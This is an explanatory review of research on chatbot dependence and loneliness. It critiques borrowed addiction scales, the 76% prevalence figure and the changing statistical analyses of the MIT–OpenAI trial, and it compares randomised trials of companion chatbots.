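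Huang and colleagues (2024), who ran the panel study of 3,843 adolescents mentioned earlier, adapted smartphone addiction scales. Other teams adapted scales for social media or computers, and Marriott and Pitardi (2024) took seven items from a scale of fast food addiction. In these adaptations, a statement about feeling restless without a smartphone, for example, becomes one about feeling restless without AI. The emotional dependence scale in the MIT–OpenAI trial came from research on romantic relationships and covers feelings such as intense longing for a partner.

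Borrowing items from phone or gambling scales saves years of work, and some of them may transfer well. But it assumes that trouble with chatbots looks similar, and researchers are still trying to find out whether it does.

Many of the resulting scales also combine different things in a single score. Dagnino and colleagues examined a questionnaire that Long and colleagues (2025) used with learners. Some items are about loss of control, such as finding it difficult to stop using ChatGPT. Others are about attachment, such as seeing ChatGPT as an intimate friend. Still others are about preference, such as always choosing ChatGPT to look things up. A student who relies on ChatGPT for every essay and a widower who talks to it every evening could therefore get the same score.

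Calling a chatbot a friend is also weak evidence of dependence. In a survey of 1,000 American users of AI companions by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, 31% considered their chatbot a friend. All of them would score points on an item about friendship, whether the chatbot had helped them, harmed them or done neither.

Scale names can mislead in other ways. The Dependence on AI scale by Morales-García and colleagues (2024) has five parts, one of which measures fear of personal obsolescence. Someone who rarely uses AI but worries that it will take their job could score high on that part. Five other studies in the review used this scale.

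Dagnino and colleagues then compared what each study set out to measure with the items it used. Of the six studies that aimed to measure psychological and emotional dependence, only one used items that mainly measured it. Four used items about addictive or compulsive behaviour, and the last did not fit any single category.

Some scale developers share these concerns. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, wrote 20 new items for Chinese college students because they considered the adapted scales inadequate. *Development of the GAI Dependence Scale* makes a similar criticism and defines dependence as uncontrollable overuse that harms daily life. New items are an improvement, but researchers still need to check them against something other than another questionnaire.

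Diel and colleagues noted a lack of clinical checks. This is partly because there is no agreed diagnosis to check against. According to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, the World Health Organization's ICD-11 recognises gambling disorder and gaming disorder. The American psychiatric manual, the DSM-5-TR, recognises gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as needing more study. Neither includes a diagnosis for problematic chatbot use.

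Developers could check a scale by having clinicians interview 100 high scorers and 100 low scorers without knowing their scores. The clinicians would judge whether each person had lost control of their chatbot use and was suffering as a result. If their judgments did not distinguish the two groups, the scale would be measuring something else.

### The 76% figure

Diel and colleagues, citing a survey by Zhang and colleagues, report that 76% of 1,000 chatbot users showed light to moderate dependence. Later in the review, they describe the same result as mild to moderate problematic use in over 76% of regular users, and offer it as a first insight into how common the problem is.

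The text of the review includes neither the questions nor the cut-offs, so a reader can't tell what a "lightly" dependent person agreed with, or whether the other 24% were severely dependent or not dependent at all. The change from "dependence" to "problematic use" also matters, because different scales have those names.

Another study shows that the share of people classed as problematic users depends heavily on the cut-off. Suh and colleagues gave 114 adults a modified version of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Yu and colleagues (2024) had based on the criteria for internet gaming disorder. The items cover preoccupation with the chatbot, lost sleep, hiding one's use and turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety. Only 6.1% of participants scored above the midpoint, and 23.7% disagreed with every item.

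The same answers can produce very different rates of dependence, depending on the cut-off. Counting everyone above the midpoint as dependent would give a rate of about 6%, while counting everyone who did not reject every item as at least lightly dependent would give 76%. The match with the published figure is not evidence that Zhang and colleagues set their cut-off this way.

Some scales set their cut-offs at percentiles of the sample's own scores, which fixes in advance roughly what share of the sample falls into each category. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* describes a questionnaire that classes scores below the sample's 25th percentile as low and scores at or above the 75th as high. About half of that sample will therefore be moderate and a quarter high, however healthy everyone is. A journalist could truthfully report that three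 in four researchers were at moderate or high risk of AI addiction, but that figure results from the cut-offs and gives no information about how common addiction is among researchers.

Writers should therefore not use the 76% figure to argue about how many people are dependent on chatbots unless they also report the questions and cut-offs behind it.

### The dispute over "ChatGPT addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, argue that researchers should not call intensive chatbot use an addiction. They count at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. In their view, the label requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment (trouble managing ordinary life), and they find no such evidence in the research.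 They compare worry about chatbot addiction to earlier panics about new technologies, and warn that it could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation.

Their argument depends on whether signs of trouble with a drug are also signs of trouble with a tool. A person who needs more and more heroin has developed tolerance, but a person who uses ChatGPT more each month may simply have found more uses for it. If "my best friend" replaced "ChatGPT" in a typical dependence scale, many happy people would agree that they think about this friend often, turn to them when anxious and would be upset to lose them.

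Researchers have had the same argument about social media. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) questions using a single total score to sort people into pathological and recreational users. A teenager who thinks about Instagram all day but is doing fine can get the same total as one who is failing at school because of it.

Scale developers reply that they are not diagnosing anyone. *Development and Validation of Artificial Intelligence Addiction Scale for Researchers* presents its questionnaire as an assessment of risky habits, and a high score as a reason for reflection or for an employer to pay attention. This is a fair defence of using a scale for screening, but it is less convincing when the scale has "addiction" in its name, and it fails when someone uses the cut-offs to estimate how many people are addicted.

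Other researchers defend the concept itself. Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, argue that personalised replies and emotional validation could turn support into dependence. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites an experiment in Bogotá in which young adults, under some conditions, found AI tools more rewarding than money. Measuring behaviour is an improvement on another questionnaire, but preferring a tool to money does not by itself show addiction, because people also give up money for things they simply find useful.

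The best evidence on this side comes from users' own accounts. Diel and colleagues describe an analysis by Namvarpour and colleagues of forum posts about teenagers' overreliance on Character.AI. The posters described failed attempts to stop, lost sleep and falling grades, the kinds of consequences that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues say are missing from the research. But the posters chose to write about their problems, and nobody confirmed what they wrote, so we can't tell from the posts how common such problems are.

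The critics are right that a high score on these scales has not been shown to mean addiction. Some people may still have a serious problem, and poor scales could miss them as well as flag the wrong people.

### Questionnaires, logs and automated labels

Companies can check questionnaires against records of what people do. Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, did this on a large scale with users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with the chatbot.

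A language model labeled the conversations. It first checked for five broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. If it found a relevant theme, it then checked for more specific details, such as whether the user was seeking support or the chatbot had used a pet name. To protect privacy, nobody read the conversations.

Descriptions of the study's size vary. The full paper reports over 3 million conversations and roughly 36 million automated classifications, while the abstract on the MIT Media Lab's website reports over 4 million conversations. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) refers to nearly 40 million interactions, which looks like a count of classifications, since each conversation received several.

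The team also surveyed users through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website and got 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from heavy users. A heavy user was anyone who had ranked among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day of the study. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website, although voice mode had at first been available only on phones.

Emotional conversations were concentrated in a small group. Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, most triggered a typical label in fewer than 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth, the labels appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

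People who said in the survey that they considered ChatGPT a friend also had more conversations labelled as emotional. The survey and the labels have different weaknesses, so their agreement on this point is good evidence that both measured something real. But although the dataset contained millions of conversations, this comparison included only around 400 people, because it required a completed survey and mostly English conversations.

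Heavy users and randomly chosen users gave broadly similar survey answers, but some labels, including the one for pet names, appeared more than twice as often among heavy users. People may not notice, or may not admit, how they talk to a chatbot. But it was the chatbot that used the pet names, so that label partly describes the chatbot's behavior.

The labels also have validity problems. The label for affectionate language covers appreciation too, and its examples include thanking the chatbot for being there, so it may count ordinary politeness as affection. The labels may also miss people who depend deeply on a chatbot but say nothing emotional to it. Phang and colleagues describe the labels as a rough summary of how people talk, and tested them on only a small set of internal examples.

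Long conversations cause another error. In the trial, the team labelled messages one at a time and counted a conversation as emotional if any message triggered the label. If the software wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 5% of five-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones, even if none is emotional. Heavy users have longer conversations, so they will look more emotional than they are. When the researchers corrected for length, the heaviest users' scores fell relative to the others', but the overall pattern remained.

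Logs of time spent also involve guesswork, although they seem more objective. For voice chats, researchers can add up the lengths of the recordings. For text, Phang and colleagues counted the gap between two messages if it was under a minute, and otherwise assumed 15 seconds. Five minutes spent writing about a divorce would count as 15 seconds. The method tended to underestimate time when compared with actual recordings. A company's logs also omit people's use of other companies' chatbots.

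Self-reports can cover every chatbot a person uses, but they depend on memory and on how researchers combine the answers. Suh and colleagues asked how often people used each of 13 platforms and kept only the highest frequency, so a person who uses one chatbot daily counts the same as a person who uses four daily.

Logs are a more accurate record than memory of how much people use one product, but researchers have to ask people how lonely they feel. The automated labels are useful for finding the small group of people whose conversations are often emotional, but researchers then need to ask those people how they are doing.

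### How measurement changes a correlation

Noise in a scale makes relationships look weaker than they are. If the noise in two scales is independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first scale × reliability of second scale)

Suppose the true correlation between loneliness and dependence is 0.30. A researcher measures dependence with a reliability of 0.8, and loneliness, using a very short scale, with a reliability of 0.6. The observed correlation will be about 0.30 × √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.21. To have a good chance of detecting it, the researcher needs about 180 people instead of 85. A small study with unreliable scales can therefore easily miss a real harm or benefit.

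Shared items, by contrast, raise the correlation. Suppose loneliness and dependence are unrelated and each scale has ten items, but two of the "dependence" items are copied from the loneliness scale, perhaps about having nobody else to talk to. If items about the same thing correlate at 0.3 on average, the two totals will correlate at about 0.23.

A published correlation of about 0.2 could thus come from a true correlation of 0.3 weakened by measurement noise, or from two borrowed items when there is no true relationship. Reading the items helps to tell these cases apart, but adding participants doesn't.

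Suh and colleagues dropped two items from the problematic-use scale, on irritability without access and failed attempts to cut down, because they overlapped with a dependence scale in the same survey. The drawback is that those two items are among the closest to what most people mean by addiction.

Another overlap remained in the main finding, that people who use AI for emotional purposes report more problematic use (a correlation of 0.69). One of the two items measuring emotional purposes was about using AI to manage feelings, and the problematic-use scale includes turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Part of the 0.69 probably comes from people answering much the same question twice. How often people used AI, which overlaps less with the scale, correlated with problematic use at 0.44.

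### Checks to make on any scale

1. Read the items before the title. If the paper doesn't print them, look for the paper that introduced the scale, and make sure the number of items matches.
2. For each item, think of a healthy person who would agree with it. If that is easy for most of the items, a high score doesn't indicate harm.
3. Replace the chatbot with a phone, a car or a close friend. Items that still sound alarming, such as missing work or lying about one's use, are the most informative.
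4. Find out who the scale was tested on and what has changed since. A scale tested on Chinese students may work differently with retired Americans, and dropping items or changing the answer options makes old cut-offs useless.
5. Find out where the cut-offs came from. Clinical interviews are the best source. Percentiles of the study's own sample can't show how common a problem is.
6. When two scales correlate, put their items side by side and look for repeats. Then check the reliability of both, because below about 0.7 a weak correlation may be hiding a stronger one.
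7. Look for any measure that doesn't depend on the same person's answers on the same day, such as logs, school grades or a relative's account.

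## Checking the analysis plan: the MIT–OpenAI trial

Researchers can measure the right things and still analyse them badly. In 2025, the MIT–OpenAI team published two accounts of its 981-person trial, with different answers to its main question. In March, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reported that people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud ended the month less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed for the same length of time. In October, the team reported no significant differences between the groups.

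### What the researchers assigned

Participants had to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three modes of conversation: text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and emotionally responsive. They also assigned the topics. Some people could talk about anything they liked, others received a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, and the rest received a daily impersonal prompt. OpenAI's *Affective Use Study*, the company's announcement of the trial, gives whether remote work makes people more productive as an example of an impersonal prompt. The three modes and three kinds of topic made nine conditions, with about 109 people in each.

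The two voice versions differed from the text version in the content of their replies as well as in sound, because the researchers gave them their own written instructions. If voice had helped, the trial could not have shown whether the speech or the instructions caused the benefit.

The four outcomes, all measured by questionnaire, were loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The participants were about 40 years old on average, nearly half already typed to ChatGPT at least a few times a week, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. During the trial, they used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes.

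Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can compare chatbot designs but can't measure the effect of adopting a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly over the month in all conditions, and so did socialising. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the change of season could explain both. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) did include a control group in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, which had 183 participants, and found no overall effect.

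Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled finished the trial, which weakened it before any analysis began. Random assignment balances the groups at the start, but dropout can undo that balance. If lonely people tired of text sooner than of a lively voice, the text group would have lost its loneliest members and looked healthier than it should.

The other weakness is that the researchers measured the starting scores for dependence and problematic use after the first week. This is understandable, since it's hard to ask people how attached they are to a chatbot they haven't used. But if the engaging voice had made people more dependent within days, the starting scores would already include that effect, and adjusting for them would remove it.

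### The March and October results

In the March analysis, Fang and colleagues used regression, which estimates how an outcome differs between groups while holding other measured variables equal. They predicted each person's score at week four from the assigned mode and topic, adjusting for starting score, age, gender and average daily minutes of use.

With minutes of use held equal, people assigned the neutral voice scored 0.04 points lower than people assigned text on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, and those assigned the engaging voice scored 0.03 points lower. On a dependence scale from 1 to 5, the two voice groups scored 0.07 and 0.11 points lower than the text group. People assigned personal topics scored 0.03 points higher on loneliness than those who could talk about anything, but 0.06 points lower on dependence.

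The effects on loneliness were about 0.05 standard deviations of the starting scores or less, and the largest effect on dependence was about 0.15. The March benefits of voice were therefore small, even taken at face value.

In the same models, more daily use was associated with worse scores on all four outcomes, with coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness, 0.04 for problematic use, 0.05 for reduced socialising and 0.10 for dependence.

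The October version has a slightly different title, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, and a very different abstract.

| Comparison | March 2025 version | October 2025 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Voice against text | Less loneliness, dependence and problematic use with voice, at equal minutes | No significant effect |
| Personal against open topics | More loneliness, less dependence and less problematic use with personal topics, at equal minutes | No significant effect |
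| More daily use against less | Worse on all four outcomes | Consistently worse outcomes, whatever the assigned condition |

The October abstract does not mention the effect of personal topics on dependence as an exception. Abstracts can leave out isolated results, so anyone citing the March finding that personal conversations lower dependence should first check it against the October tables.

With about 327 people in each mode, a trial can reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations in final scores, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for starting scores. The October finding of no significant effect is therefore decent evidence against large differences between these versions of ChatGPT over four weeks, but effects as small as those claimed in March on loneliness could still exist.

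### Holding time equal

The March models were wrong partly because they adjusted for minutes of use. People with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. The assigned chatbot had changed how long people talked, but the models compared the groups as if they had all talked for the same amount of time.

If large plates make people gain weight by getting them to eat more, a study that compares only people who ate the same amount would miss that effect. Similarly, an engaging voice might make people dependent by keeping them talking, and comparing only people who talked for the same number of minutes would miss it.

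Adjusting for minutes also undoes some of the random assignment. Someone who types to ChatGPT for six minutes a day is unusually keen for the text group, while someone who talks to the engaging voice for six minutes is average for the voice group. The adjustment therefore compares keen text users with average voice users. If keen users tend to be lonelier or more easily attached, voice will look protective even if it has no effect.

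We can estimate how much this matters. In a linear model,

overall difference = difference at equal minutes + (slope for time × difference in minutes)

At equal minutes of use, people with the engaging voice scored 0.11 lower on dependence than people with text. But they spent 1.81 more minutes with the chatbot, and the slope of dependence on time was 0.10. The March charts plot time in minutes. If the slope is also per minute, the overall difference is −0.11 + 0.10 × 1.81, or about +0.07, and people with the engaging voice would have ended the month slightly more dependent than people with text. If the slope is per some larger unit of time, the apparent benefit would shrink but might not reverse.

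Fang and colleagues did state that they had adjusted for time, as did Phang and colleagues, whose companion paper reports that voice was linked to better wellbeing "when controlling for usage duration". Few readers will realise that this adjustment changes the question. A developer deciding whether to release a voice mode wants to know how it affects the people who get it, including through any extra time they spend on it.

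### Counting each person five times

But adjusting for time can't be the whole explanation, because the appendix to the March version already included models that used the repeated questionnaires and adjusted for time. Those models showed no significant effect of the assigned conditions, in line with the October conclusion.

The models behind the March headlines also seem to have wrongly counted each participant as five independent observations, one for each round of questionnaires. Their table lists 981 observations but 4,896 residual degrees of freedom, a figure that should be slightly below the number of independent observations, or about 970 for 981 people. Five rows per person gives 981 × 5 = 4,905 rows, and subtracting nine estimated coefficients gives exactly 4,896.

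Each person had only one final score, so copying it into five rows would add no information. But the software would count each row as a separate person. Standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate, shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so they would be too small by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of five).

After a correction of that size, eight of the nine significant effects of voice or personal topics in Fang and colleagues' March text would no longer be significant. For example, the neutral voice's effect on dependence had a *p* value of 0.0002, which rises to about 0.10 with a standard error 2.2 times larger. Only the engaging voice's effect on dependence would remain significant, with a *p* of roughly 0.01.

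Readers can make this check without the data by comparing the degrees of freedom with the number of participants and asking for an explanation when the degrees of freedom are several times larger.

### Sixteen tests and one registration

The March models compared two voices with text and two kinds of topic with open conversation, on four outcomes each. That makes 16 tests. If none of the conditions had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be

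1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56

or 56%. The real tests weren't independent, since they involved the same people and overlapping outcomes, so 56% is only a guide. But it's still far from the 5% that most readers assume when they see one significant result.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one for multiple testing, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.003 here. Five of the nine March results would pass this threshold on their published *p* values, so multiple testing alone can't explain why the results disappeared. None would pass with the larger standard errors.

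Fang and colleagues then ran the models again to see whether the effects of voice and topic depended on how long people talked. This added another 16 tests, bringing the chance of at least one false positive to 81% if all 32 were independent. Some of the most quotable March findings came from this second round, including the claim that impersonal conversations made heavy users more dependent.

Preregistration is supposed to limit this kind of freedom. The joint announcement, MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, describes the trial as preregistered. The March version gives the registration number, 197755 on the website AsPredicted, and prints the registered research questions in an appendix.

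A study can register its question without specifying the analysis. "Does voice affect loneliness?" doesn't settle whether to adjust for minutes of use, which of four outcomes matters most, or how to account for running 16 tests. The two versions of this trial share one registration but disagree, so either the registration left the decisive choices open or the team departed from it at least once. Either way, the word "preregistered" in an announcement gave readers little protection.

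A reader checking a registration should look for a named main outcome, a list of the variables the researchers will adjust for, and a rule for handling multiple statistical tests.

The October version of the preprint is better because it leads with the assigned conditions, whose effects a randomised trial can test. It would be unfair to treat a team that corrected its claims as less trustworthy than one that didn't.

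### Nobody assigned the heavy use

The finding that heavier users did worse appears in both versions and is the one most people remember. The researchers told everyone to talk for at least five minutes, but each person chose whether to talk for longer. The comparison between heavy and light users is therefore observational, even though the data come from a randomised trial.

Lonely people may have talked for longer. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, the year-long panel study, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. A confounder could also link longer use to loneliness. For example, someone who is off work with a bad back has more time for ChatGPT and sees fewer colleagues. Problematic use poses a further difficulty because the questionnaire covers excessive use, and heavier users will tend to score higher on that almost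 by definition.

Adjusting for starting scores helps account for loneliness that existed before the trial, but not for events during it, such as a break-up in the second week that leads to both more loneliness and more late-night chats. MIT Media Lab acknowledges in its announcement that the design cannot establish whether duration of use caused the outcomes.

Random assignment to the engaging voice group raised daily use by 42%, or 1.81 minutes, compared with the text group. If every extra minute raised dependence by 0.10 points, that increase should have added about 0.18 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation. The October abstract reports no significant effect of the conditions. This is only weak evidence against the idea that time itself caused the harm, because the voice could have had some benefit that offset the harm, and the 0.10 slope may not be per minute.

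A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could assign some people five minutes a day and others thirty, then compare the two groups, keeping people in their assigned group even if they ignored the instructions.

### The critique by Ophir and colleagues

Two months after the March version appeared, Ophir and colleagues (2025) argued in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* that it did not support claims of harm. Their main reason was reverse causation, and they were right about this. Their argument is weaker where they propose a remedy, which is to analyse each person's *change* in loneliness instead of the final score adjusted for the starting score.

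Ophir and colleagues imagine a participant called Jonny, who starts with the worst possible loneliness score, 32, and improves to 22 while using the chatbot heavily. He is still lonelier than most people at the end. They argue that the March model would link his heavy use to his high final score without accounting for his improvement.

It wouldn't, because the model already knows where he started. Write the March model as

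final = *a* + *b* × start + *c* × time

where *c* is the link between time and loneliness. Subtracting the starting score from both sides gives

final − start = *a* + (*b* − 1) × start + *c* × time

The outcome is now change, and *c* is the same. Jonny's scores, which fall from 4.0 to 2.75 on the 1-to-4 scale, show why. With a *b* of 0.88, as in the March results, the model would predict that someone who starts at 4.0 finishes at about 3.8. Jonny finishes about a point below that. If heavy users were generally like Jonny, the model would link heavy use to *less* loneliness.

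The two methods do differ if researchers analyse change and leave out the starting score. Suppose heavy users are half a point lonelier than light users, nobody changes, and 20% of the variation in scores within each group is noise. Adjusting for the noisy starting score removes only 80% of the half-point gap, so heavy users still seem to end up 0.1 points lonelier. A plain change score correctly gives zero, so Ophir and colleagues' remedy works in this situation.

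In other situations, a plain change score is misleading. If people chat more because they had a bad week just before the trial, they'll tend to recover anyway, and the recovery will look like an effect of the chatbot. Plain change scores would erase the March link of 0.03 only if heavier users had started lonelier by roughly 0.25 points for each unit of time, about eight times the size of the link. Comparing the starting scores of light and heavy users would show whether that's plausible. Neither method can correct for the break-up in the second week.

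Ophir and colleagues also called the effects too small to matter, and treated a coefficient of 0.05 as a correlation of about 0.05. That conversion works only if both variables are measured in standard deviations. If the coefficient for loneliness is in points per minute of daily use, then ten extra minutes a day correspond to a difference of 0.3 points, more than a third of a standard deviation. The March text gives no unit beside the coefficient, so the link could be modest or substantial.

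They had a better point about the comparison groups. Fang and colleagues compared personal topics with open conversation, but people who can talk about anything may well choose something personal, so impersonal topics would have made a clearer comparison.

Ophir and colleagues were too lenient about the trial's evidence of benefits. After rejecting the claim that heavy use was harmful, they proposed that the main message should be that participants were less lonely afterwards, especially with the engaging voice. But the trial had no comparison group for the fall in loneliness, so this benefit is no better supported than the harm they rejected, and the October version withdrew the claim that the engaging voice had an advantage. They also argued that five minutes a day is too little to make anyone lonelier, but then it is presumably also too little to make anyone much less lonely.

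The MIT and OpenAI researchers say plainly that their trial doesn't show chatbots to be safe. Four weeks may be too short for dependence to develop, people who use chatbots for hours may fare differently, and people already in distress may react worse than the average participant. The researchers recommend trials that assign participants an amount of use and include a group receiving conventional psychological treatment.

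### OpenAI's role and the headlines

Four of the trial's 11 authors worked at OpenAI, whose product they were testing, so it would be reasonable to trust a favourable finding less. But the March version was unfavourable to the company, linking heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness and dependence. The October null result suits the company better, but the reasons for preferring it are statistical and anyone can check them.

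Doubts about the study also affected safety work inside OpenAI. The New York Times' *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Safety researchers said the study gave them the idea of nudging people in marathon sessions to take a break. Three employees said that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed, and that the idea lapsed for months. The objection to its size was weak, because 981 people is a respectable number for a trial like this. The objection to its design was sound with regard to heavy use, but it gave no reason to think that marathon sessions were harmless.

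The press mostly reported the March findings on heavy use, and headlines varied in how much they claimed. Bloomberg's headline accurately described "links" between ChatGPT use and loneliness. Fortune's suggested that ChatGPT might be making frequent users lonelier, which is a tentative causal claim. Tech.co's *Study Finds ChatGPT Is Addictive* made the strongest claim, but after a week with the chatbot, participants' average scores were only 1.45 for dependence and 1.20 for problematic use, on scales with a minimum of 1. The Tech.co article describes a subset of emotionally reliant users, but the headline omits that limit.

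Other articles had headlines that implied a cause but included the right caution further down. The Decoder's *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds* acknowledges that the researchers couldn't prove cause and effect. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the trial had no group without ChatGPT.

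A research repository at Stanford University still lists the trial with the March abstract by Fang and colleagues, so readers there will find benefits of voice that the team no longer reports. It's worth checking for a newer version of any preprint before citing it.

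## Why randomised trials on loneliness and wellbeing disagree

Everyone in the MIT–OpenAI trial used ChatGPT, so it could not show whether having a chatbot leaves people better or worse off than not having one. Other randomised trials come closer to answering that question, but their results seem at first to contradict each other.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) found that people felt less lonely after 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot. *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) found that two weeks with a supportive chatbot did little for new university students. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect on loneliness after three weeks with Replika, a popular companion app. In the French trial, Fréget and colleagues found that four weeks of daily personal conversations made people lonelier.

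Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, worked on two more trials. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, studied the effects of a single session of advice from GPT-4o. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave people a month with chatbots that tried to befriend them to varying degrees. Zhao and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT users to stop using it.

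Differences in the table are in standard deviations unless it gives another unit.

| Trial | People | Length | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single chat | 1,381 | 15 minutes | A chatbot that did only sums, unit conversions and grammar | Loneliness lower by 0.3 to 0.5 |
| De Freitas and colleagues, daily chats | 676 who finished | 7 days | Answering a daily survey | Loneliness about 5 points out of 100 lower just after chatting |
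| Li | 296 students | 14 days | A one-sentence journal, or texting another student | Loneliness down about 2% with the chatbot, 2% with the journal and 9% with a student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 21 days | Word games | No significant difference in loneliness |
| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One 20-minute chat, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | A chat about hobbies with the same model | Wellbeing lower by 0.09 straight after, and by 0.02 (not significant) at follow-up |
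| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | A colder version of the same chatbot | Emotional health 0.00, social health 0.04 higher (neither significant) |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 28 days | Carrying on as usual | More loneliness, in a trial planned to detect effects of about 0.06 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 14 days without AI assistants | One day without them | Less loneliness (coefficient −0.10) |

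### Relief that is gone by the next day

In the largest experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people rated their loneliness before and after spending 15 minutes with one of three chatbots. One was a caring companion called Jessie. Another was a general assistant that helped with any topic but gave no emotional replies. The third did arithmetic, converted units and checked grammar, and declined all other requests. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and by 2.1 points with the general assistant. It did not change significantly with the third chatbot.

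People may say they feel better just because a researcher has asked them the same question twice. To check this, the team ran another experiment in which 713 people answered the loneliness questions only once, after the chat. Jessie's users still scored 11.3 points lower on loneliness than people who used the limited chatbot.

The size of this effect depends partly on how it is calculated. In the three-chatbot experiment, the reported effect size is 0.30 for the drop in loneliness with Jessie and 0.50 for the comparison between Jessie and the limited chatbot, although the two differences are almost the same (8.7 and 9.2 points). The first effect size is the difference divided by the spread of loneliness scores between people (about 29 points), while the second uses the spread of people's changes in loneliness (about 19 points). Dividing both differences by the larger spread gives 0.30 and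 0.32. The 0.50 from this experiment and a 0.30 from another trial may therefore represent the same effect.

The week-long trial matters more for judging whether chatbots provide lasting relief from loneliness. Some people talked to the chatbot Jessie for 15 minutes a day, while others only answered the loneliness questions. Just after chatting, Jessie's users were about 5 points less lonely than the survey-only group, but this compares one group at its best moment of the day with another at an ordinary moment. Before each day's chat, Jessie's users averaged 36.6 points, and the published figures imply an average of about 36 for the survey-only group. The previous day's chat therefore had no visible effect on loneliness by the time of the next one.

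De Freitas accepts this reading. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), he describes the relief in his own trial as acute and says it did not accumulate from session to session.

Li's team saw the same pattern. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, students felt less negative after texting the chatbot than after writing in a journal, but after two weeks the chatbot had eased their loneliness no more than the journal had. Interviewed by Hepburn for *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, Li called the chatbot a "digital painkiller". The French participants also enjoyed their conversations, as Osmonbekov reports, but ended the month lonelier.

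A company's claim that its chatbot relieves loneliness and a critic's reply that it doesn't make people less lonely can both be true, because the company is describing the next ten minutes and the critic is describing the next month.

### Wanting a chatbot more while enjoying it less

Kirk and colleagues measured both wellbeing and feelings about the chatbot. They altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. People talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

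In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the advantage had shrunk to 4 points. The warmer versions also lifted people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but this benefit faded too. People with the warmer versions reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended and nearly 6 points more interest in having an AI companion in future. After the month, none of these differences appeared in measures of emotional or social health. A team could therefore have reported either no effect or a worrying one, depending on whether it measured only loneliness or only attachment.

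Kirk and colleagues reported that 23.0% of people in this trial showed "signals of dependency formation", but this figure needs careful interpretation. They sorted people into four profiles by how their liking for the chatbot and their sadness at parting, the measure of wanting, changed over the month. The 23.0% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. If the team sorted people only by whether each rating rose or fell, small random changes would put many healthy people in this group. According to the published percentages, liking fell for about 41% of people and wanting rose for about 68%. If the two changes were independent, about 28% of people would fit the profile by chance.

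The comparison between versions is better evidence because chance affects every version alike. For every 23 people who had a warmer version rather than a colder one, about one more person ended up with this profile. This effect of the design is modest, and the profile is not a diagnosis.

### What the other group was doing

A small early experiment by De Freitas and colleagues shows how much the comparison condition matters. People spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting alone doing nothing. Loneliness fell by 6.8 points with the chatbot, 7.1 with the stranger and 3.1 with YouTube, and it rose by 4.9 among those who did nothing.

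The effect attributed to the same 6.8-point drop therefore depends on the comparison. The chatbot reduced loneliness by nearly 12 points compared with doing nothing, by less than 4 compared with YouTube, and not at all compared with a stranger. The 12-point figure is the most favourable to the chatbot but the least realistic, because few people spend a lonely evening without a phone or a television.

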